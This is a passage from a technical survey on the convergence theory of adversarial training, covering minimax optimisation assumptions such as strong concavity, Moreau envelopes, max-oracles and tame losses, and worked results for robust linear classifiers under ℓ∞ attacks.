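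A max-oracle, a subroutine that always returns a perturbation whose loss is within τ of the inner maximum, would remove the difficulty for the trainer. Jin and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses, gradient descent with such an oracle approaches stationarity for φ at a polynomial rate, up to an error that depends on τ. This is consistent with the hardness results because it assumes that the inner maximisation is already solved, and maximising the loss of even a single ReLU network is NP-hard in general.

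### Reaching local minimax points

Gradient methods can also stop at the wrong kind of stationary pair, such as the origin in the cosine example, where the attacker is at a minimum of the loss. In 2023, Chae and colleagues asked whether any first-order method converges only to local minimax points. Hu and Simchi-Levi gave a partial answer in November 2026 with a method that uses one gradient and one comparison of two loss values per step.

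The trainer moves slowly and the attacker quickly. A third variable follows δ with a lag and pulls it back, which damps spirals like the one seen with θδ. The method then tries a random perturbation near the new δ and adopts it if it raises the loss by more than a set margin. This lets the attacker leave a point where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a local maximum. The margin shrinks as the gradients do but must stay positive. On θδ, a version with no margin accepted about half of the random moves and never settled.

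Hu and Simchi-Levi tested the method on two losses where the origin is a stationary pair but not a local maximum for the attacker. Starting close to the origin, the new method moved away and approached a local minimax point on both losses. Two earlier gradient methods converged to the origin on the first loss, and some of their variables kept oscillating on the second. Without the comparisons, the new method went to the origin on both.

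Their theorems assume that g has bounded second derivatives and that neither player faces constraints. The target must also be *nondegenerate*, meaning that the full matrix of second derivatives is invertible, and *calm*, meaning that the attacker need only respond in proportion to the change in the weights. The method converges to any such point if it starts close enough. It converges to a calm local minimax point with probability one from any non-stationary start if at least one such point exists and every stationary pair is nondegenerate.

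The global guarantee relies on random restarts, one of which eventually lands near a solution, but there is no bound on how long this takes, and in high dimensions it could take a very long time. The theorems also do not cover adversarial training, because it constrains δ and usually involves ReLU kinks. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open how to set the margin when gradients and comparisons are noisy, as they are when training uses random batches.

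## Which convergence guarantees survive for general losses?

No gradient method can quickly find a stationary pair for every smooth loss, so each convergence theorem for adversarial training needs a further assumption about the inner problem. The fastest rates require g to be strongly concave in δ, which a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy cannot satisfy. Weaker assumptions cover more losses but give slower rates or no rate at all.

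### Strong concavity

Strong concavity makes the robust loss φ smooth because it limits how fast the maximiser can move. Let δ* be the maximiser at weights θ and δ′ the maximiser at θ′. No move within S improves on either of them, so

∇_δ g(θ,δ*)·(δ′ − δ*) ≤ 0 and ∇_δ g(θ′,δ′)·(δ′ − δ*) ≥ 0.

Strong concavity at θ′ adds

(∇_δ g(θ′,δ′) − ∇_δ g(θ′,δ*))·(δ′ − δ*) ≤ −μ‖δ′ − δ*‖².

Together, the three inequalities give

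μ‖δ′ − δ*‖² ≤ (∇_δ g(θ′,δ*) − ∇_δ g(θ,δ*))·(δ′ − δ*) ≤ L‖θ′ − θ‖ ‖δ′ − δ*‖.

The maximiser therefore moves at most L/μ times as far as the weights, which gives the second term in φ's smoothness constant, L + L²/μ.

For example, let g(θ,δ) = θδ − (μ/2)δ², and let φ(θ) be its maximum over δ between −1 and 1. The maximiser is θ/μ, clipped to the interval, so φ equals θ²/(2μ) when |θ| ≤ μ and |θ| − μ/2 otherwise. Without the quadratic term, φ would be |θ|. The quadratic term replaces the kink at θ = 0 with a parabola whose slope changes at rate 1/μ.

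Wang and colleagues extend the SGD theorem for φ to attacks that stop early. They assume that the gradients of g are Lipschitz, that g is μ-strongly concave in δ, and that the gradient noise has variance at most σ². They measure the attack's error with their first-order stationary condition, the largest rise in the loss that the input gradient predicts for any allowed move. If this is at most c for every perturbation, then for a suitable constant step size and a long enough run of T steps

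average over t of E‖∇φ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(L_φΔ/T) + 2K²c/μ.

Here L_φ is the smoothness constant of φ, Δ is the gap between φ(θ₀) and the lowest value of φ, and the weight gradient changes by at most K times the distance between two perturbations. The first term falls as 1/√T, but the second does not shrink with more training.

The second term depends on c/μ because, under strong concavity, a perturbation δ̂ with a small predicted rise c must be close to the maximiser δ*, with μ‖δ̂ − δ*‖² ≤ c. The weight gradient at δ̂ is therefore wrong by at most K√(c/μ). Without strong concavity, c could be zero at a perturbation far from the maximiser.

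The bound can be too loose to be useful. In the example above, K = 1 and the slope of φ never exceeds 1. But for μ = 0.01 and c = 0.1 the second term is 20, so the bound allows a slope of about 4.5. Late in PGD training, most perturbations have c above 0.1.

Their theorem concerns a training scheme that stops attacking a picture once its value of c falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero, so the attack becomes stronger during training. On a wide CIFAR10 network, this gave 48.7% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The theorem does not explain the improvement, because its bound is lowest when every attack is as accurate as possible, but Wang and colleagues found that weak attacks early in training made the final network more robust.

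### Why ReLU networks are not concave

The cross-entropy loss of a piecewise-linear network cannot be strongly concave in δ for any μ. It is convex within each activation region, and no function can be both convex and strongly concave there.

Even ordinary concavity fails unless the perturbation has no effect on the loss. A concave loss would be both convex and concave on each region, and therefore affine there. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the gaps between the logits, so it can be affine in δ only if those gaps are constant. The loss would then be constant on each region and, by continuity, on the whole perturbation set.

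The inner problem becomes easier as ε shrinks because the loss is nearly linear over short distances. Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem becomes more concave, but for a ReLU network the reverse is closer to the truth, since a small enough perturbation set usually lies within a single activation region, where the loss is convex.

### Penalising large perturbations

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtain strong concavity by changing the attacker's problem. They replace the hard limit ε with a penalty on distance. In the simplest case, the attacker maximises

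g(θ,δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖².

If the input gradient of g changes at rate at most L, any γ above L makes the penalised objective strongly concave with μ = γ − L. For perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε, the original robust loss φ exceeds the penalised maximum by at most γε²/2.

The disadvantage of a large penalty is that it keeps the perturbations small. At the penalised maximum the input gradient equals γδ, so if the gradient's norm is at most G, the perturbation's norm is at most G/γ. The guarantee therefore covers only an attacker who is heavily penalised for distance, and the bound on φ becomes loose for larger ε.

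The method also needs smooth activations, because no quadratic penalty can remove an upward kink. For example, two ReLU units can compute the |δ| term in the loss g(θ,δ) = |δ| + θδ. At θ = 0, the penalised loss |δ| − (γ/2)δ² has two equal peaks, at δ = ±1/γ, however large γ is. The maximum of the penalised loss over δ is (1 + |θ|)²/(2γ), which has a kink at θ = 0.

### Weak convexity and the Moreau envelope

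Without strong concavity φ can have kinks, but smoothness of g in the weights still limits their shape. Suppose that, for every fixed δ, the weight gradient of g changes at rate at most L. Then g can curve downward at rate at most L, so g(θ,δ) + (L/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ. The maximum of convex functions is convex, and

max over δ in S of [g(θ,δ) + (L/2)‖θ‖²] = φ(θ) + (L/2)‖θ‖².

So φ is weakly convex. The argument uses nothing about how g depends on δ.

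The size of the gradient is a poor measure of progress for such functions. The slope of |θ| is 1 at θ = 0.01 and also at θ = 100, so it gives no sign that the first point is almost at the minimum. The usual remedy is the *Moreau envelope*,

M(θ) = min over θ′ of φ(θ′) + L‖θ′ − θ‖².

The quadratic term makes the function being minimised strongly convex in θ′, so it has a single minimiser θ̂. The envelope is differentiable, with gradient 2L(θ − θ̂). If this gradient has length at most ν, then θ lies within ν/(2L) of θ̂, and φ has a subgradient of length at most ν at θ̂. A small envelope gradient thus means that the weights are near an almost stationary point, even if the gradient of φ at the weights is large.

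For φ = |θ| and L = 1, the envelope is θ² when |θ| ≤ ½ and |θ| − ¼ otherwise. At θ = 0.01 its slope is 0.02.

### Concave inner problems

If g is smooth and concave in δ, gradient methods can reach either kind of stationarity in polynomial time. The table gives the number of gradient computations needed to reach accuracy ν, as compiled by Zhang and colleagues, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

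| Method | Small envelope gradient of φ | Stationary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Descent-ascent with two step sizes | ν⁻⁶ | – |
| Smoothed descent-ascent | ν⁻⁴ | ν⁻⁴ |
| The same with a penalty on δ | ν⁻⁴ | ν⁻³ |
| Nested methods such as Minimax-PPA | ν⁻³ | ν^(−5/2) |
| MC-EGM (2026) | ν⁻³ | ν^(−5/2) |

For ν = 0.01, these powers range from 10¹² down to 10⁵. The nested methods solve an auxiliary problem to high accuracy at every step. Zhang and colleagues' new method, MC-EGM, reaches the same powers with at most three gradient computations per step and no auxiliary problem. They also prove that no method in a broad class of gradient methods can improve on either power.

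The method combines both ways of smoothing a kink. It subtracts a small penalty (r/2)‖δ‖² from the loss and adds L‖θ − z‖², which pulls the weights θ towards a moving centre z. The modified objective is strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in δ, so it has exactly one saddle point. The method takes one corrected gradient step in θ and δ towards that point, then moves z a little towards the new weights.

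The rates follow from the size of the penalty. When the inner problem is strongly concave with constant r, the complexity is proportional to √(L/r)/ν². Finding a point with a small envelope gradient requires a penalty of order ν² to keep the bias within the target accuracy, so the complexity is of order ν⁻³. For a stationary pair, the penalty can be of order ν, which reduces the complexity to order ν^(−5/2).

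If g is already μ-strongly concave, no penalty is needed and the complexity is √(L/μ)/ν², again the best possible for this class of methods. *A first-order method for nonconvex-strongly-concave constrained minimax optimization* (Lu and Mei, 2024) had reached the same rate up to a logarithmic factor. When constraints link the two players' choices, that method's complexity rises to about ν^(−7/2).

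Zhang and colleagues tested their method, MC-EGM, on a small robust-training problem with 20 MNIST digits. Each digit had ten fixed candidate images, and the attacker chose one set of ten mixing weights shared by all the digits. The loss is linear in the mixing weights, so the inner problem is concave for any network. With a warm-up, MC-EGM reached the target accuracy after 4,807 gradient computations, compared with 6,882 for the best earlier method.

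Their theory does not cover this test because the network had ReLU and max-pooling units, and they do not treat the measured accuracy as proof of stationarity. Mixing a fixed list of perturbations makes any inner problem concave, but it protects only against those on the list.

### No concavity, but a reliable attack

φ is weakly convex even when the inner problem is not concave, so a convergence theorem is still possible if the inner problem can be solved some other way. Jin and colleagues assume a max-oracle that always returns a perturbation whose loss is within τ of the maximum. Their proof is short and shows how the attack's error affects the guarantee.

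Let v be the weight gradient at the perturbation δ̂ that the oracle returns for weights θₜ, and let θ̂ be the minimiser in the definition of M(θₜ). Smoothness gives

g(θ̂,δ̂) ≥ g(θₜ,δ̂) + v·(θ̂ − θₜ) − (L/2)‖θ̂ − θₜ‖².

The left side is at most φ(θ̂), and g(θₜ,δ̂) is at least φ(θₜ) − τ. Strong convexity of the function that defines the envelope gives φ(θₜ) − φ(θ̂) ≥ (3L/2)‖θₜ − θ̂‖². Putting these together,

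v·(θₜ − θ̂) ≥ L‖θₜ − θ̂‖² − τ.

So a step against v heads towards θ̂, unless the weights are already within √(τ/L) of it. If no weight gradient is longer than G, a step of size η therefore changes the envelope by

M(θₜ₊₁) − M(θₜ) ≤ −(η/2)‖∇M(θₜ)‖² + 2Lητ + Lη²G².

This is the counterpart of the one-step descent inequality for SGD. The robust loss may rise at a kink, but apart from the two error terms its envelope falls. Adding up T steps gives

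average over t of ‖∇M(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2(M(θ₀) − φ*)/(ηT) + 2LηG² + 4Lτ,

where φ* is the lowest value of φ. With η proportional to 1/√T, the first two terms fall like 1/√T. The last term, 4Lτ, remains. Jin and colleagues prove this bound for the expected squared envelope gradient at the method's output.

For L = 100 and τ = 0.01, the last term is 4. After a long run, the weights would typically be within about 0.01 of a point where φ has a subgradient of length at most about 2. The last term contains no μ, so unlike the error term of Wang and colleagues, it does not grow when the inner problem has a flat peak.

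The proof also works if τ varies from step to step, in which case only its average over the run matters. Within a batch, the shortfall is averaged over the images, so a few badly failed attacks have limited effect. But the theorem needs a bound on the shortfall from the *global* maximum, and nobody can measure that shortfall for a large network.

### Covering the perturbation set with samples

In principle, an algorithm could build its own max-oracle by trying enough perturbations. Let β be the *coverage radius* of the sampled perturbations, the greatest distance from any allowed perturbation to the nearest sampled one. If the loss changes by at most L times the distance moved, the highest sampled loss is within Lβ of the maximum.

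*A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* improves this to order β² by adding to the loss at each sampled perturbation δ a gain that is certain to be available nearby:

q(θ,δ) = g(θ,δ) + max over z in S of [∇_δ g(θ,δ)·(z − δ) − (L̂/2)‖z − δ‖²].

L̂ is slightly larger than the smoothness constant of g, so the bracket is never larger than the actual gain from moving to z. Therefore q lies between g and φ, and the largest sampled value of q is within L̂β² of φ. The algorithm replaces this maximum with a smooth approximation, takes projected gradient steps, then repeats this with more samples and less smoothing. The point it returns is approximately stationary for the sampled problem.

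This method needs neither concavity nor an oracle, but g must be twice continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU. The number of samples is a greater obstacle for images. Any two corners of an ℓ∞ ball are at least 2ε apart, so a coverage radius below ε requires a separate sample for each corner. A 784-pixel digit would need at least 2⁷⁸⁴ samples. The experiments used a toy problem and logistic regression on two datasets.

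### Where ReLU breaks weak convexity

The max-oracle theorem still needs g to be smooth in the weights, so it does not cover even a single ReLU unit with a negative output weight. Let g(θ,δ) = −ReLU(θ), which does not depend on the perturbation δ, so every attack solves the inner maximisation exactly. The slope of φ drops from 0 to −1 at θ = 0. Adding (ρ/2)θ² changes the slope continuously and cannot cancel this drop, so φ is not weakly convex for any ρ.

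The Moreau envelope moves this downward kink to θ = −1/(4L) without smoothing it. At that point, the minimisation problem that defines the envelope has two solutions, −1/(4L) and 1/(4L). The envelope is flat to the left of the point and has slope −1 to the right.

The proof fails at its first inequality. If θₜ is just below zero, v is zero, but g falls linearly as soon as the weight passes zero, whereas smoothness would allow it to fall only quadratically.

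### Tame losses and exact maximisers

ReLU networks are tame, which was enough for convergence in ordinary training. *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems* (Pauwels, 2021) extends that kind of result to functions defined as maxima. The *ridge method* finds a maximiser, takes a subgradient there and moves the weights in the opposite direction. It does not require g to be smooth or concave.

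The theorem assumes that g is tame and locally Lipschitz, that the weights stay bounded, and that the step sizes tend to zero while their sum is infinite. Then φ(θₜ) converges, and at every limit point of θₜ some weighted average of the permitted subgradients is zero. The theorem gives no convergence rate. Pauwels states it for an unrestricted δ, but one can extend a loss defined on a perturbation set S to δ outside S by taking the loss at the nearest point of S minus the distance to that point, which leaves the maximisers unchanged.

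The method makes two demands on the attack. Each perturbation must be an exact global maximiser, with no allowance for a shortfall τ. And the weight subgradient u must come from a pair (u,0) in the Clarke subdifferential of g with respect to θ and δ *together*. In other words, the subgradient has to treat the maximiser as stationary for the attacker. Ordinary adversarial training does not enforce this second condition, and an example shows that it matters. Let

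g(θ,δ) = θ − 2 max(θ − δ, δ − θ), with θ and δ between −1 and 1.

The best perturbation is δ = θ, which makes the second term zero, so φ(θ) = θ and training should lower θ. At that perturbation the two entries of the maximum tie. Software assigns the whole slope to the first entry, as it does in max-pooling, and computes a weight derivative of 1 − 2 = −1. Each update then raises θ by η, and the robust loss rises with it until θ reaches 1. This happens even with an exact attack and a unique maximiser, at any step size.

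The joint derivative is (−1,2) on one side of the kink and (3,−2) on the other. Their equal-weight average, (1,0), is the only weighted average whose δ-part is zero, and it gives the correct slope of 1. An attack that ends slightly to one side of the kink returns a slope of −1 or 3, so the updates are right on average only if attacks end on each side equally often.

The measure-zero argument of Mądry and colleagues does not help here, because the attacker moves to the kink whatever the weights are. This can also occur with standard losses. For a ReLU network with cross-entropy, a strict local maximum inside the perturbation set must lie on a kink. But if g has no kink at the maximiser, the ordinary weight gradient is the one Pauwels requires. This holds even at a corner of an ℓ∞ ball, as long as no unit is at its kink there.

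Even with the joint condition, the formula can return values that are not Clarke subgradients of φ. Pauwels proves that for tame losses it still gives a conservative field, so such values can occur only on a set of measure zero. This result can fail without tameness. He constructs a non-tame Lipschitz function for which φ(θ) = θ on [0,1] but the formula can return 0 everywhere, so the method might never move.

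### Finite-time results without smoothness

Finding a point where the Clarke subdifferential has an element shorter than ν is intractable for Lipschitz functions in general. To obtain a rate for functions with arbitrary kinks, researchers therefore use a weaker condition called *Goldstein stationarity*. The weights are Goldstein stationary if the convex hull of all Clarke subgradients at points within a radius r of the weights contains a vector of length at most ν.

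Goldstein stationarity suits weights that bounce across a kink. In Kumar's example with λ = 1, the weights alternate between two positions, and both are Goldstein stationary for r = 0.01 and any ν because the minimum lies within r of each.

A Goldstein stationary point need not be near a stationary point, because the averaged subgradients may come from different places. The function eˣ cos y has gradient (1,0) at the origin and (−1,0) at (0,π). The origin is therefore Goldstein stationary for r = π, although the function's gradient is never zero. Rescaling the inputs gives a similar example for any positive radius.

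Shi and Luo (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, prove finite-time bounds of this type. They point out that earlier results for non-smooth losses assumed weak convexity, which can fail for ReLU networks. Their methods need only a Lipschitz loss and estimate slopes from loss values instead of computing gradients. The loss must still be concave in δ, however. For n weights and d input dimensions, the bound for a Goldstein stationary point of φ grows like

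n^(11/2) · d / (r⁵ν⁸).

For the network in the MNIST test of Zhang and colleagues, which has 11,978 weights, the first factor alone is about 3 × 10²².

In *Inexact Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization and Applications*, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2025) drop the concavity assumption as well. Each step of their method uses approximate values of the inner maximum at two neighbouring settings of the weights. They prove that the method comes close to a stationary point of a smoothed version of the problem in finite time, and they name adversarial training among the applications. Since the method uses no gradients, it avoids the false derivative in the example above.

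It remains sensitive to the attack's shortfall, though. The usual two-point estimate of the slope is

(n/(2r)) (φ(θ + ru) − φ(θ − ru)) u,

where u is a random direction of length 1. If each value of φ can be too low by up to τ, the estimate can be wrong by nτ/(2r). With a million weights and r = 0.01, a shortfall of one millionth could cause an error of 50. The two errors may partly cancel when the attack falls short by similar amounts at both points, but a guarantee cannot rely on that.

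### The assumptions compared

In the table, "1/√T" refers to the average squared gradient after T steps, and powers of ν give the number of gradient computations or loss evaluations. The last column applies to a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Rate | Does a ReLU network satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| g smooth and μ-strongly concave in δ | Small gradient of φ, up to 2K²c/μ | 1/√T | No, the loss is convex in each activation region |
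| g smooth, with a quadratic penalty γ > L | Small gradient of the penalised robust loss | 1/√T | No, the penalty cannot remove upward kinks |
| g smooth, and concave in δ | Small envelope gradient of φ | ν⁻³ | No, unless the perturbation has no effect |
| g smooth in θ, with a max-oracle of error τ | Small envelope gradient of φ, up to 4Lτ | 1/√T | No, because of kinks in the weights, and τ is unknown |
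| g twice continuously differentiable, with samples covering S | Approximate stationarity for a sampled problem within L̂β² of φ | None stated here, and the sample size is exponential in the dimension | No |
| g Lipschitz, and concave in δ | Goldstein stationarity for φ | ν⁻⁸ for fixed r, times n^(11/2)d | Lipschitz for bounded weights, but not concave |
| φ Lipschitz, with accurate values of the inner maximum | Near-stationarity for a smoothed problem | Finite-time | Lipschitz for bounded weights, but the accuracy is unknown |
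| g tame, with an exact maximiser and a joint subgradient | Limit points are stationary in a weak sense | None | Tame, but exact maximisation is NP-hard and training does not enforce the joint condition |

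## What does the linear case show?

A linear classifier removes two of the three obstacles to a convergence theorem. It has no ReLU or max-pooling units, and a simple formula gives its worst perturbation, so the inner maximisation can be solved exactly. The third obstacle remains, because several perturbations can tie for worst. The robust loss is also convex in the weights, which rules out poor local minima. Since the inner problem is solved exactly, any remaining difficulty with gradient descent must come from the outer minimisation over the weights.

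### The robust loss in closed form

Write w for the classifier's weights and let the label y be 1 or −1. The classifier answers with the sign of x·w, and the usual loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y x·w)). The attacker therefore wants y(x + δ)·w to be as small as possible. Each pixel contributes separately to this sum. Changing pixel j by at most ε can lower the sum by at most ε|wⱼ|, and δⱼ = −yε sign(wⱼ) achieves this. Over all pixels the attacker gains ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The robust loss for one example is therefore

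φ(w) = ln(1 + exp(−y x·w + ε‖w‖₁)).

FGSM finds this perturbation in one step, so a longer attack cannot do better. The *robust margin* is m = y x·w − ε‖w‖₁. It is positive exactly when the classifier is correct on x under every allowed perturbation.

The robust loss has a kink wherever a weight is zero, because every change to that pixel then gives the same loss. Let λ = 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is close to 0 for examples that are safe from attack and close to 1 for badly misclassified ones. The slope of φ with respect to wⱼ is λ(ε sign(wⱼ) − y xⱼ), so it jumps by 2ελ as wⱼ passes zero. If |xⱼ| is less than ε, the slope is negative to the left of zero and positive to the right, so with a single training example the best value for that weight is exactly zero.

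### Two steps by hand

Let x = (2, 0.1), y = 1 and ε = 1. The attacker can reverse the sign of the second pixel, so the second weight should be zero. A gradient step is

w′ = w + ηλ(x − ε sign(w)).

Take η = 1, start from w = 0, and treat the sign of zero as zero, as PyTorch does. At the start m = 0 and λ = ½, so the first step leads to (1, 0.05). The robust margin there is 0.955 and λ is about 0.278, so the second step leads to

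(1, 0.05) + 0.278 · (1, −0.9) ≈ (1.278, −0.200).

The second weight has crossed its kink and is now four times as far from zero as before. It keeps crossing in later steps. The robust loss still falls, because the growth of the first weight more than compensates. That changes if the picture has 20 pixels of value 0.1 instead of one:

| Step | Weights, one small pixel | φ | First weight and each small weight, 20 small pixels | φ |
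|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0, 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1, 0.05 | 0.33 | 1, 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.28, −0.20 | 0.30 | 1.48, −0.38 | 6.83 |
| 3 | 1.54, 0.08 | 0.21 | 2.47, 0.72 | 10.51 |
| 4 | 1.72, −0.09 | 0.18 | 3.47, −0.18 | 0.95 |

All 20 small weights cross the kink together, and each one adds to ‖w‖₁. A smaller step size would reduce these swings but also slow the growth of the first weight.

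### The robust max-margin direction

The data are *robustly separable* if some weights give every training example a positive robust margin. In that case, scaling up those weights brings the loss as close to zero as we like, but it never reaches zero. The loss therefore has no minimum to converge to, and the weights grow without bound during training. We can still ask how fast the loss falls and which direction the weights approach.

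The *robust max-margin direction* is the w of Euclidean length 1 that makes the smallest robust margin as large as possible:

maximise over ‖w‖₂ = 1: min over i of (yᵢ xᵢ·w − ε‖w‖₁).

Let γ be this maximum. For example, take the points (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label 1, and ε = 1/4. If both weights are non-negative, the robust margins are w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4, and the smaller one is w₁/4. A negative w₂ makes both margins smaller than w₁/4. The robust max-margin direction is therefore (1, 0), with γ = 1/4. Without an attacker, the max-margin direction would be that of (2, 1), about 27° away.

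Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that adversarial training approaches the robust max-margin direction. In one of their examples, the points (10, 1) and (−10, −1) have opposite labels and ε = 0.5. The weights approach the direction of (9.5, 0.5) because the attacker moves each coordinate 0.5 towards zero. For ℓ2 attacks, the direction is the same as in ordinary training because the attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂, which is the same for all weight vectors of equal length. But if ε is chosen close enough to the largest margin, the weights approach that direction much faster than in ordinary training.

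The proofs hold only for very small step sizes. Feng and Paudice note that the permitted step size shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of inputs. For ℓ∞ attacks, Li and colleagues also avoided the kinks by replacing each |wⱼ| with √(wⱼ² + κ) for a small κ. Their step size is then 1/(1 + 2ε/√κ)², which is about 1/40,000 for ε = 0.1 and κ = 10⁻⁶ and tends to zero as κ does.

In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues made the steps infinitely small, so that training runs in continuous time. They did this to avoid technical problems at the kinks, problems they say do not affect where the weights end up.

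They also showed that the solution gradient descent approaches can generalise poorly. Gradient descent favours weights with a small Euclidean length, but robustness to ℓ∞ attacks often depends more on a small ‖w‖₁. If only k of d inputs matter, the attack term in their error bound is about √(d/k) times larger for solutions with a small Euclidean length than for those with a small ‖w‖₁, or ten times larger with 10 relevant inputs out of 1,000. In simulations, coordinate descent, which favours a small ‖w‖₁, had a smaller gap between robust training and test accuracy than gradient descent.

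### Any constant step size converges

Feng and Paudice removed the restriction on step size. They proved that, for robustly separable data and any constant step size η, gradient descent started from zero approaches the robust max-margin direction. After t steps, its distance from that direction is of order ln ln t / ln t, compared with 1/√(ln t) in the earlier theorem. On each fixed dataset, the robust loss falls as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors.

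The proof splits w into a part along the robust max-margin direction and a part perpendicular to it. Each perturbed example moves the weights at least ηγλ along the max-margin direction, whatever the attack. The part along that direction therefore grows at least as fast as ln t, and Feng and Paudice show that the perpendicular part grows no faster than ln ln t.

When the loss is |θ|, a constant step size makes the weights oscillate forever, because the slope has magnitude 1 on both sides of the kink. In the linear case, the slopes on both sides of the kink are proportional to λ, which shrinks as the examples become safe, so the steps get shorter even though η stays the same.

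If ε is so large that the data are not robustly separable, however, Li and colleagues show that the robust loss has a finite minimum, at the same weights as ordinary training with a penalty on ‖w‖₁. They use the exponential loss, which is close to the logistic loss when margins are large. The penalty often makes some weights exactly zero. The loss has a kink where a weight is zero, and its slope does not shrink to zero near the kink, so a constant step size can keep these weights oscillating around zero.

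The rate ln ln t / ln t is the best possible, and the two-point example above attains it. The first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, so their ratio shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, which is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.15 after a billion. Convergence is this slow because the gradient shrinks as the robust margins grow, and so it turns the weights less and less. Kinks don't cause the slowness, since both weights stay positive after the first step and training never crosses a kink.

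### A dataset for every time budget

The 1/t bound holds on each dataset, but its constant depends on the dataset. Feng and Paudice also proved that no bound can hold for all robustly separable datasets, even if the trainer tunes the step size. For any ε between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T greater than 64/ε, there is a dataset on which gradient descent from zero has a robust loss of at least ln(1 + ε/192) after T steps, whatever the constant step size.

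The dataset contains a single example with label 1,

x = (2, 1/q, …, 1/q), where q = 4T² and there are q² small entries.

This example enlarges the one with 20 small pixels. The Euclidean length of x is √5 for every T. The robust max-margin direction puts all the weight on the first entry, and γ = 2 − ε.

To see why every step size fails, let ε = 1 and T = 100, so that there are 1.6 billion small entries of 1/40,000. The proof treats two ranges of η separately:

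- If η is below about 0.0069, progress is too slow. The first weight grows by at most η per step, so the robust margin is at most 0.69 after 100 steps. The loss began at 0.69 and is still at least 0.41.
- If η is larger, the small weights swing back and forth across zero together. The first weight adds at most 4ηT to the robust margin, but the small weights subtract at least ηεT²/2. The loss after 100 steps is at least 17.

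The general constant ln(1 + ε/192) is only 0.005 for ε = 1, so the theorem's bound is far weaker than what the proof gives in this case.

The loss on this dataset also rises infinitely often. Consider two consecutive steps, late in training, in which the small weights go from positive to negative and back. The value of λ hardly changes between them. The growth of the first weight raises the robust margin by about 2ηλ(2 − ε)². Each small weight moves down by ηλ(ε − 1/q) and then up by ηλ(ε + 1/q), so it ends 2ηλ/q further from zero. Over all q² small weights, this lowers the margin by 2ηλ(εq − 1). The net change is

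2ηλ[(2 − ε)² − (εq − 1)],

which is negative because q is so large. The loss must therefore have risen in at least one of the two steps. Feng and Paudice prove that such pairs of steps never stop occurring. The rises do not depend on the convention for the sign of zero, since they happen between points where every weight is nonzero.

The loss on the same dataset still tends to zero, as the positive theorem requires. That theorem applies to a fixed dataset with no limit on the number of training steps, and its constants grow with the number of inputs. For the negative theorem, the number of steps T is fixed first, and the dataset is then chosen to have so many inputs that T steps are not enough. The dataset depends on T, so no single dataset prevents gradient descent from eventually succeeding.

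The construction is unlike ordinary data. Since ε is less than 2, T must be at least 33, and the construction then has about 19 million inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit. The theorem rules out a guarantee that depends only on the number of examples, their length and the robust margin γ, but it does not show that a constant step size works badly on MNIST.

### Why ordinary logistic regression is faster

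Without an attacker, such a guarantee exists. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, studied separable examples of length at most 1. If η is large, the loss may swing up and down at first, but after a limited number of steps, roughly proportional to η, it falls at every step. A larger η lengthens the unstable phase and speeds up the stable one. The best balance is to make η proportional to the planned number of steps T, which gives

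loss after T steps ≤ 480 ln²(γ⁴T²)/(γ⁴T²),

where γ is now the ordinary margin. T must be at least proportional to the number of examples, but the number of inputs does not appear. For γ = 0.5 and T = 100,000, the step size is about 208 and the bound is 0.0003. Ten times as many steps lower the bound about 66-fold. The early swings are necessary for this speed: Wu and colleagues give a two-example dataset on which the loss is at least of order 1/T if it never rises.

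The unstable phase ends because the logistic loss flattens as it falls. For examples of length at most 1, its curvature is never greater than the loss. Once the loss is below 1/η, the curvature is too small for a step of size η to overshoot, and it remains too small. In the adversarial version, the slope jumps at a kink however low the loss is. The jump of 2ελ shrinks as training goes on, but it remains a jump, and the SGD theorem requires the slope to change gradually.

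### Removing the kinks

A different algorithm avoids the problem. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, introduced one extra variable s in place of ε‖w‖₁. Up to a scaling factor, they minimise the average of

ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ xᵢ·w + s)), subject to s ≥ ε‖w‖₁.

The loss increases with s, so at the best solution s equals ε‖w‖₁ and the problem is the same as before. But the function is now smooth, with kinks only in the constraint, and projected gradient descent can minimise it over w and s. The projection shrinks every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero.

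In the example with x = (2, 0.1), the gradient step from zero gives w = (1, 0.05) and s = −0.5. The projection then subtracts 0.75 from the size of each weight, stopping at zero, which gives w = (0.25, 0) and s = 0.25. The second weight reaches its best value, zero, after one step and stays there.

Ribeiro and colleagues compare convergence rates after k steps. Following the gradient at the FGSM perturbation, as in ordinary adversarial training, gives a bound of order 1/√k. Projected gradient descent gives 1/k, and adding momentum gives 1/k². The 1/√k bound is also proportional to the largest possible slope, which grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The 1/k bound depends on the smoothness constant, which depends on the lengths of the examples instead.

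This makes a large difference on the dataset that Feng and Paudice construct, where x has length √5 regardless of the number of inputs. For ε = 1 and T = 100 steps, the standard bound for projected gradient descent guarantees a loss below 0.18, while plain gradient descent cannot get below 0.41 with any constant step size. The slow progress therefore comes from taking plain gradient steps across the kinks, not from the difficulty of the minimisation problem itself. The remedy relies on knowing that the attacker gains exactly ε‖w‖₁, and networks with hidden layers have no comparable formula.

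## What has been proved for neural networks?

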